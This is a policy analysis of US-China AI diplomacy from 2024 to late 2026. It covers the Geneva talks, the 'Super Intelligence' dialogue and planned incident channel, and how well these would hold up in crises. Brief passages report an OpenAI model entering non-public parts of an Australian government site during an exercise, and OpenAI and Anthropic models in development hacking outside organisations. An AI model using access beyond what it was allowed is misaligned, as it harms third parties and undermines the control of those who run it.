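Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Their officials held one round of talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries.

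The two sides published separate accounts of the Geneva meeting. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's Foreign Ministry said its delegation had objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments announced no date for another round, and none took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

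Taiwan probably does not explain why the AI talks never resumed. Beijing halted nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan two months after the Geneva meeting, but it did not extend that halt to AI. In late August 2024, after Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had visited Beijing, China's Foreign Ministry said the two governments would hold a second round of AI talks at an appropriate time. It also promised a video call between theatre commanders, which took place that September. If Beijing had been withholding talks because of Taiwan, it would more likely have refused the military call.

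Neither government is known to have explained why the round was not held. The most likely reasons are that the delegations wanted to discuss different things and that time ran out. The Americans wanted to talk about dangerous uses of AI, and the Chinese wanted relief from controls on advanced chips, which the Biden administration kept tightening until its last weeks. After the US election of November 2024, Beijing also had little reason to start a process with officials who were about to leave office.

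Biden and Xi reached one understanding on AI before then, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Their statement does not mention AI in early warning or planning, where a faulty system could mislead the people who decide whether to use the weapons. It also set up no meeting or procedure for checking that either side complies.

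Beijing agreed to the joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons four months after halting the arms control talks, and in the same month that its defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart. The dispute over Taiwan therefore did not stop Xi from making the statement, though a statement by two presidents who are meeting anyway requires much less of Beijing than a series of talks.

### From Beijing to New York

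When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two delegations discussed AI again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent also said that keeping the US lead in AI was "of utmost importance", and that Beijing was interested in guardrails because of that lead. Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists about the visit in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and they were unsure how much the newly announced channels would achieve.

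The passages on AI that the two governments published in September do not mention the protocol. By then American officials were more interested in warnings. At trade talks in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, they proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The two sides also discussed sharing information about AI risks (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). Bessent called the talks "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

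China's Commerce Ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some headlines shortened this to "first dialogue on AI", which is wrong because the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva. The ministry's wording was accurate because diplomats and security officials had held the Geneva talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade negotiations, led the New York session, as CCTV News reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) ("Commerce Ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI").

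Both governments had recently treated calls to restrain AI as a trick by the other side. That September, the heads of several American AI companies asked for stricter regulation after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media dismissed warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Because both sides were so suspicious, they could agree on a dialogue and a warning line much more easily than on limits on what companies may build.

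Trump ruled out anything stronger just before he met Xi on 24 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Xi's position was somewhat different. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he pressed for safeguards to keep AI under human control and told Trump that the two countries should together guard against its misuse.

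The leaders finished their meetings without announcing an agreement on AI. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still reported that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement and that US officials had said only that they were planning an incident line. The White House published an agreement on AI a few hours later, late on Friday night.

### How the American and Chinese texts differ

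The American version is a three-sentence passage in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version, also three sentences long, is the seventh of the eight results that China's Foreign Ministry listed the next day.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
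| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House said both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials have not adopted the term. It does not appear in the Chinese list of results, and a few days later a Chinese spokesperson offered to continue exchanges through an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

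A government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could exploit the difference between the two names. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, Washington could argue that a failure in an ordinary military or commercial system fell outside the AI incident channel. But the White House has used the term simply to mean "artificial intelligence", so the difference has probably mattered little so far.

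The difference over the date is smaller but easier to check. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments call the planned meeting the "next" exchange, so they evidently count the New York talks as the first.

Washington also set a limit on where the talks may lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan quoted him. China had argued almost the opposite in Geneva, where it wanted a leading role for the United Nations. In the September texts, the two governments avoid the disagreement by promising only to "exchange views".

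### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent, He and the US trade representative spoke by video on 6 November. Xinhua's published summary, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI. It records the Chinese side's "serious concern" about recent US trade restrictions.

Four days later, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what Washington wants from the AI Dialogue. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would "advance" it. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*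 (2026), a Reuters story. China's summary of the September agreement mentions neither subject, so Beijing may not have accepted this American agenda.

On 17 November, a week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had still not announced a date for the AI talks apart from the Shenzhen summit itself.

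Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account mentions no session of the AI Dialogue. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in the same city, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

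The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the 2024 statement, whereas the Chinese account of Shenzhen includes only a general remark by Xi about human control and does not mention military decisions. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a person approves each strike or only that a person switched the system on.

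The two leaders discussed AI in November, and Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, was in Shenzhen with Trump. Either government could count that as the promised exchange, but neither is known to have announced a separate session of officials with its own agenda and delegations.

Officials could have held an AI session without reporting it yet. China's Commerce Ministry announced the New York AI talks several days after they had ended. It also waited until 19 November to disclose that the new Board of Trade, a joint body for negotiating tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on the 13th, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By December, however, officials had less and less reason to keep quiet about a meeting that both governments had publicly promised, so it is more likely that the leaders' conversation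 replaced the session or that the session was delayed.

### What is still undecided about the AI incident channel?

The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. In September the United States proposed alerts about national security threats. By November, according to EconoTimes, Bessent was describing a channel for either side to report a serious incident involving its own models. The two descriptions cover different events. A Chinese model that leaked a company's customer records might be serious without threatening national security, and a terrorist group could threaten national security with a model from neither country.

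In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The case fits Bessent's description in that the model was American, but the site belonged to a third country and the known damage was slight. Neither government has published anything from which an American official could tell whether to warn Beijing about such a case. The official would also have to hear of it first, since companies, not governments, run most of these models.

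No published rule sets how fast a government must send or answer a warning. Bessent said only that notification should be swift. The Defense Telephone Link does have deadlines, of two days for requesting a call and one day for answering the request. But an incident in which a model was spreading across computer networks could be over before either deadline passed.

The governments also have not said who will staff the channel or what the recipient of a warning should do. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that Washington and Beijing share no criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A warning might even make that mistake more likely. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had got into Chinese computers by accident,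 Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, and the two sides have not agreed on a way to check.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two governments begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could delay even that. Such exchanges would give officials practice dealing with each other before they had to share bad news. Kelly and colleagues argued similarly in September that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

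There is no public report of anyone testing or using the AI incident channel, and it may not exist yet. On 10 November Bessent was still speaking of it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: the US will focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China at APEC in Shenzhen"), reported that he hoped to build it jointly with China. Berkowitz noted that some commentators have likened it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is premature, because operators of that hotline, which opened in 1963, exchanged test messages every hour.

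### Which ministries run the talks?

Since 2024, responsibility for AI talks has moved from security and diplomatic officials to economic ones. In Geneva that year, White House security staff and the State Department met China's Foreign Ministry. In 2026 the US Treasury met a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy, and China's Commerce Ministry said follow-up would continue under the trade consultations. Neither September text specifies which ministries will run the AI Dialogue, but Bessent treated it as his responsibility in November, so economic officials are probably still in charge.

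No defence official from either country is known to lead any part of the AI talks. China's September list also separates the subjects, with the AI channels among its eight numbered results and the promised military memorandum on crisis communication in a paragraph after the numbered results. If Beijing cancelled its meetings with the Pentagon over Taiwan, stopping the AI talks would take a separate decision, because the PLA does not run them.

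That protection has limits, because Beijing has suspended civilian talks too. In August 2022 it cut climate and narcotics talks, which, like the AI Dialogue, did not involve the PLA. Trade talks have a much better record of surviving crises, and the AI Dialogue may benefit from sharing their leaders and calendar.

The connection with trade also exposes the AI talks to risks that the Geneva talks faced to a lesser degree. The US restrictions on advanced AI chips are both a trade dispute and an AI dispute, and the same two men must handle both. Ng reported that the restrictions caused fresh friction in the days before the Shenzhen meeting. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the trade consultations broke down, the AI talks would lose the forum in which they take place, even without a dispute about AI safety.

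Economic officials may also be the wrong people to receive some warnings. If an AI system disrupted a military network, a message sent through the Treasury and He Lifeng's staff would still have to reach the PLA quickly. In the Hainan crisis of 2001, the Chinese military did not at first honour the Foreign Ministry's promise of access to the crew.

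## Would the AI channels survive the next crisis?

The AI Dialogue would probably survive US approval of the pending arms package for Taiwan, but it might well not survive another visit like Nancy Pelosi's. Beijing could stop the Dialogue by announcing a suspension or by never agreeing to a date. The AI incident channel could fail without any announcement if one government sent a warning and nobody with authority on the other side answered. In August 2022, Beijing left the Defense Telephone Link off its list of cuts, yet senior Chinese officers reportedly did not return American calls that week.

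### How exposed is each channel?

The table compares the two AI channels on five of the features that have helped other channels last. It leaves out the trigger because it depends on the crisis, not the channel.

| Feature | AI Dialogue | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Exposed: a US cabinet secretary and a Chinese vice-premier lead it | Unknown: neither government has named the staff |
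| Routine exchange | Exposed: each session needs a date and an agenda | Unknown: neither government has announced regular messages |
| Benefit to Beijing | Partly protected: Beijing can learn about American models and complain about chip controls | Protected: Beijing would get early warning of an American failure |
| Ministry in charge | Protected: economic officials run it | Probably protected, for the same reason |
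| Symbolic value to Washington | Exposed: the White House presented it as a result of Xi's visit | Less exposed once it works, because routine messages attract little attention |

The Dialogue is weak on rank and routine, the features best supported by evidence. The incident channel could be sturdier, but that depends on choices the two governments have not announced.

The main protection for both AI channels is their place in the trade talks. On 24 September 2026, two days before Beijing published the agreement, a New York Times reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry to confirm an emergency line for AI incidents. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to what Beijing had already published about the trade consultations and suggested asking the department responsible, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) ("Have China and the US agreed to set up an emergency hotline on AI safety?").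 The Foreign Ministry, which announced the cuts to talks in 2022 and 2024, was treating even the emergency line as another department's responsibility.

### What would Beijing cut in four possible crises?

Past cases give a rough guide to what Beijing would stop, and when.

| Crisis | Likely cuts | How soon | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump approves the $14 billion arms package | A senior visit or meeting; less probably, a broad set of military talks | One to three days | Five to eleven months if the cuts are broad |
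| A fatal collision at sea or in the air | Leaders' calls, then perhaps senior military contacts and some civilian talks | Hours for calls, days for meetings | Days for calls, four months or more for meetings |
| A senior American politician visits Taiwan | Military talks and several civilian ones | Within three days of arrival, or before the visit | Six months to two years |
| An AI incident that one government blames on the other | The AI Dialogue itself | Days | More than a year, going by a single precedent |

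Approval of the arms package would probably do the AI channels the least harm. Beijing has not suspended a broad set of talks over an arms sale since 2010, and after the record sale of December 2025 it held drills instead. The new package would be larger, but the size of a sale has been a poor predictor of Beijing's response. The long wait for approval could matter more than the size if it makes Beijing angrier, as the German Marshall Fund article predicts.

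The worst precedent for the AI Dialogue is China's halt of nuclear arms control talks in July 2024. Those talks were also civilian and new, and Beijing had left American proposals unanswered for months before it announced the halt. An early sign of trouble would therefore be Beijing not answering a proposed date. Neither government has announced a separate session for November 2026. A new arms sale cannot be the reason, because the arms package was still on hold that month.

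After the fatal midair collision in 2001, US officials could not at first reach anyone with authority by telephone. After the fatal US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing put off arms control consultations and senior military contacts. It also broke off talks with Washington on joining the World Trade Organization, though its announcement did not mention trade, and those talks did not resume until September. If Beijing responded to another fatal collision as it did to the bombing, the AI Dialogue could stop for months, even if Beijing treated the dialogue as a trade matter.

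Washington could also suspend the AI talks. Donald Rumsfeld restricted military contacts after the 2001 collision, and the Biden administration postponed Antony Blinken's trip over the balloon. If China were holding an American crew, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would find it hard to travel to Beijing to compare ways of testing AI models.

It might also be unclear whether the incident channel covers a collision. If software was steering one of the craft, the accident could count as an AI incident, but the two governments have published no rule for deciding whether it does. An unrelated AI failure in the same week would be worse, because a warning would reach Chinese officials who were already waiting for instructions about the collision.

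**A visit to Taiwan** is the most dangerous of the three familiar crises for the Dialogue. Five of the eight measures that Beijing announced after Pelosi's visit concerned civilian cooperation. The climate talks it suspended closely resemble the AI Dialogue in that diplomats ran them, they dealt with a danger to both countries, and the US president cared about them. But Beijing did not suspend economic and trade talks, so whether the Dialogue survived would depend on whether Beijing saw AI as more like climate or trade.

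The visitor's identity would matter too. Beijing reacted fairly mildly to Newt Gingrich's visit to Taiwan in 1997, though it had fewer ways to respond then. If Beijing did suspend the Dialogue, the break could be long. The climate talks resumed within 15 months, whereas the new AI talks began at the Beijing summit in May 2026, only six months before the Shenzhen meeting in November.

Beijing would probably leave the incident channel off any list of suspended talks, but that might not do much to keep it usable. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Beijing's cancellation of other military talks in 2022 left the Defense Telephone Link "effectively unusable". This is a little too strong, since the two defence ministers spoke late that year, but nobody could have relied on the line in August.

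The United States and China nearly had a disputed AI incident in the spring of 2026. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, cites CNN's account that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the findings. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake.

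If American troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that a chatbot was to blame. Chinese officials did not accept in 1999 that NATO had hit their embassy by accident, and they might have found the chatbot explanation no easier to believe. But when the near miss became public in September, the Chinese analysts Feng interviewed used it to argue for more cooperation on AI safety, though they might have responded less favorably if someone had died.

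An AI company could also cause the crisis. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were still developing had hacked outside organisations (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). If such a model broke into a Chinese bank or power company, Beijing would have to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an attack.

The closest precedent for blame over computer intrusions dates from May 2014, when US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Beijing responded by suspending the two governments' working group on cyber issues. The presidents agreed on a replacement 16 months later, when they met in September 2015. Xi also promised then that his government would not knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes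 in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the promise was short-lived and that neither government trusted the other to judge "intent". Intent would also be the central question in a dispute over an AI incident.

The incident channel might work for the first message and then go unused. The government whose model had failed would want to explain quickly, and the other would want to know what was happening to its networks. But once either leader had publicly accused the other, officials on both sides would have to be much more careful about what they admitted.

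### An illustrative estimate

The chance that Beijing cuts the AI Dialogue equals the chance that it cuts any talks multiplied by the chance that, if it does, the AI Dialogue is among them. The example below uses a large arms sale. Its numbers illustrate how the answer changes with the inputs and are not a forecast.

Beijing suspended a broad set of talks after two of ten large arms packages, or 20 percent. If smaller reprisals are included, such as its refusal to hold a ministers' meeting in 2024, the count rises to four of the ten, or 40 percent.

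The second chance, that AI is among the cuts, depends on whether Beijing treats AI like arms control or like trade. Both broad suspensions included meetings on arms control or nonproliferation, but the two smaller reprisals did not. If Beijing treats AI like arms control, the chance is therefore 100 percent on the narrow count and 50 percent on the wider one. If it treats AI like trade, the chance is zero, because none of these cuts included trade talks. The middle row of the table gives the two possibilities equal weight.

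| How Beijing treats AI | Broad suspensions only | Smaller reprisals included |
|---|---|---|
| Like arms control | 20% × 100% = 20% | 40% × 50% = 20% |
| Either way, with equal odds | 20% × 50% = 10% | 40% × 25% = 10% |
| Like trade | 20% × 0% = 0% | 40% × 0% = 0% |

The two columns agree because they are based on the same two events. A wider definition of a cut makes cuts more common but makes each one less likely to include arms control. Multiplying 40 percent from one count by 100 percent from the other would give 40 percent, which is double the right answer.

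The table's figures are much less certain than they look because they rest on few cases. Given the margin of error on the count of arms sales, the top row could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, and the middle row from about 1 to 28 percent. The count also omits the arms control halt of July 2024, which followed no single large sale, and any session postponed without an announcement.

The estimate changes further if a visit causes the crisis. Of three prominent visits (Lee Teng-hui's to the United States in 1995, Gingrich's to Taiwan in 1997 and Pelosi's to Taiwan in 2022), two led Beijing to cut both military and civilian talks, though neither set of cuts is known to have included trade. The same calculation then gives a 67 percent chance that Beijing suspends AI talks if it treats them like the other civilian talks, still zero if it treats them like trade talks, and 33 percent if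 the two are equally likely. Three visits are too few to establish a rate, but whether Beijing treats AI as trade or security clearly matters more than the exact frequency of past suspensions.

### Are the AI talks a target?

In July 2024, after Beijing halted the arms control talks, Brian Hart of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Air & Space Forces Magazine that part of Beijing's goal was "to link the Taiwan issue to other issues that Washington views as important". His reasoning would make the AI Dialogue a target for suspension if Washington values it, though he was not talking about AI.

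Some Americans do value talking with China about AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talking lets Washington see where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable. Kimmel notes that political crises have ended many US-China dialogues, and thinks the US call that went unanswered during the 2023 balloon crisis could foreshadow an AI hotline that nobody uses.

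Kimmel also polled seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. He asked them to rate twelve possible topics for talks. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of leading to progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost everything. Kimmel drew both groups largely from his own contacts, and he asked whether talks would make progress, not whether they would survive a crisis. The poll therefore mainly shows that people who have negotiated with Beijing expect less progress.

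Trump's attitude weakens Hart's argument a little. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. Beijing would gain less by suspending the talks if the US president cared little about what they produced.

The opposing view is that both governments need the talks too much to use them as leverage. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has spent seven years in unofficial AI talks with Chinese experts, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode, that they are a matter "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The Center for American Progress argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to take part, because a rogue AI that caused chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and Chinese leaders probably think an American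 company is more likely than a Chinese one to lose control of a model. Elmgren and Koh add that if both governments think they benefit from a warning channel, neither has a reason to use it as leverage.

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three American researchers, went to China in spring 2026 to discuss the danger of humans losing control of AI. They concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that there was a basis for structured talks. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a leading Beijing university, has similarly written that the two countries must decide where, not whether, to cooperate.

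Shared danger has not been enough to keep Beijing talking in the past. Climate change threatens both countries, and collisions at sea kill Chinese sailors as well as American ones, yet Beijing cut off talks on both in August 2022. Missing a year of meetings did it no visible harm, and missing a session of the AI Dialogue would do none either. Shared danger is a stronger reason to keep the incident channel open, since a government that ignored a warning about its own power grid could suffer within hours.

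The leaders' sponsorship is a stronger protection for now. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in the same article that Trump was "Xi's best option", because Beijing blames divisions within Trump's administration for the latest chip controls. Xi therefore has a reason not to cancel something he and Trump announced together.

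But this protection depends on two men getting along. Joe Biden and Xi agreed on AI talks in 2023, and their officials met once. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that channel ended mainly because general diplomats and White House aides ran it, without people who could evaluate advanced models or had authority over them. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who once managed China policy at the White House, blamed poor preparation and called the meeting "shambolic". Talks started by presidents can end when a new president takes office if no agency has an interest in continuing them.

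In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI but did not promise to keep it separate from disputes over Taiwan. Xinhua's account places that call directly before his warning that the United States should avoid "major disruptions" to relations over Taiwan. The warning covered relations as a whole, with no exception for AI.

Judging by the talks Beijing has spared, the link to trade offers the best protection against a crisis over Taiwan. But it also means that a trade fight could stop the Dialogue even without a crisis over Taiwan. The US Treasury helped to draft the chip controls that Washington announced days before the Shenzhen meeting, so Bessent is both Beijing's partner in the AI talks and one of the people behind a policy it resents. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who named the chip controls and an unfinished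 tariff deal among the main tests of the improved relationship.

### What would make the channels sturdier?

Most proposals concern the incident channel, because its design is still open. The simplest is for both sides to have duty officers available at all hours. In 2001 a few Chinese officials answered the US embassy's calls, but they had no information and no authority to make decisions. A duty officer would need standing permission to accept a warning, acknowledge it, and pass it to people who understand it.

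Elmgren and Koh suggest who those people could be. The US State Department would lead, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models. The State Department already hosts the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has experience with such a line. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and could send a warning to technical staff before it went up the political hierarchy.

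This would fix a weakness, since Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched. But it would move the line from trade officials, who have a better record of staying in touch, to the ministry that announced Beijing's suspensions of talks in 2022 and 2024. The line might keep some of both advantages if diplomats and engineers staffed it while it formally stayed part of the trade consultations.

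Regular test calls would give the staff practice and show early on whether the line was working. If Beijing stopped answering tests during a quarrel over Taiwan, Washington would have time to arrange another route before an emergency. But the tests would also give Beijing something it could stop in protest with little harm to itself, so it would help if they were frequent and routine enough to attract little attention.

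Godek and Elmgren go further in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which proposes a standing forum to agree on definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. It is partly modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). They think such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both governments see some value in them. The MMCA fits that description fairly well, yet Beijing suspended it for 20 months after Pelosi's visit. Their forum would also have military subgroups, whereas Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts for the warning channel because military bodies are more exposed to political shocks. Separate subgroups might limit the damage if Beijing could suspend the military ones without closing the rest.

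A channel is also easier to keep open if it carries notices and involves no bargaining. Elmgren and Koh would make notification voluntary and limit it to technical facts, with no discussion of who was to blame. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would similarly limit the AI Dialogue to exchanging technical practices and keep export controls off the agenda. India and Pakistan's yearly lists have lasted partly because they contain nothing to negotiate.

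Modest aims also help with domestic critics. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, accepts crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits on American AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who does want binding safety rules at home, has proposed a secure line to Beijing modelled on the Moscow hotline, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). In China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual reporting of safety incidents. But the newsletter AI Safety in China quotes her as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone defines. A simple exchange of notices would meet her objection more easily than joint testing of models.

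A drawback of a narrow channel is that it covers fewer incidents. Elmgren and Koh would use other mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents that one government attributes to the other. In a disputed case, officials might not know for days whether the incident was of that kind, and they would need to be able to use the channel before they had decided.

The two governments could also promise in writing to keep the AI line open, and to accept and acknowledge warnings whatever else is happening between them. The MMCA requires written notice from a government that cannot attend, but has no rule on attending during a political dispute. When China's Foreign Ministry halted the arms control talks in 2024, it said that Washington had damaged "the political atmosphere necessary" for them, as Metro Vaartha reported. The promise would need to apply even when that atmosphere is missing. Beijing could still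 break it, but a Chinese duty officer who feared blame for talking to Americans could cite it. Partly because separate agreements covered missile launch notices, Washington and Moscow kept sending them after their main treaty collapsed.

Experts outside government can serve as a backup by continuing to talk when officials do not. The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University began about three years before Pelosi's visit and have outlasted both that crisis and the official talks in Geneva. Edelman said these talks are valuable because they explore ideas that governments can later deny or adopt. That deniability limits them in an emergency, because a professor cannot confirm on Washington's behalf that an intrusion was accidental. The experts could still tell officials whom to call, much as Joseph Prueher used private contacts around Jiang Zemin in 2001.

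CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, would add a technical backup. The institute describes it as a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict or keeping it from escalating. It could help if an AI incident disabled or compromised ordinary networks, but not if a government received the message and chose not to answer.

### Can any design make a government pick up the phone?

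No design can guarantee that an AI channel will survive the next crisis. Beijing refused the Pentagon's call about the balloon in February 2023, although the line worked and the caller was the US defence secretary. The Center for American Progress recommends an "AI red phone" but acknowledges that such lines have a mixed record.

Still, Chinese officials have failed to answer for different reasons, and a better-designed channel could address some of them. On the first day of the 2001 crisis, they probably had no authority to speak. Giving a duty officer standing permission to respond would help with that. In 2023 they chose not to answer, and better equipment or staff would not have changed that decision.

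A warning also requires less of the recipient than a conversation does. In 1999 and 2001, Chinese leaders accepted letters while avoiding calls, because reading a letter committed them to nothing. An incident channel built around written messages, with an automatic receipt, could let Beijing receive a warning without seeming willing to talk. If an American model were spreading through Chinese networks, Washington could send the technical details at once, and Chinese engineers could act on them while their leaders decided whether to reply.

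An American warning would not work if stopping the incident required both sides to act together, or if Beijing suspected a trick. Chinese engineers would hesitate to follow instructions from the country whose model was attacking them. Regular exchanges between crises would help, because engineers who had checked a few American notices and found them accurate would have some reason to believe the next one.
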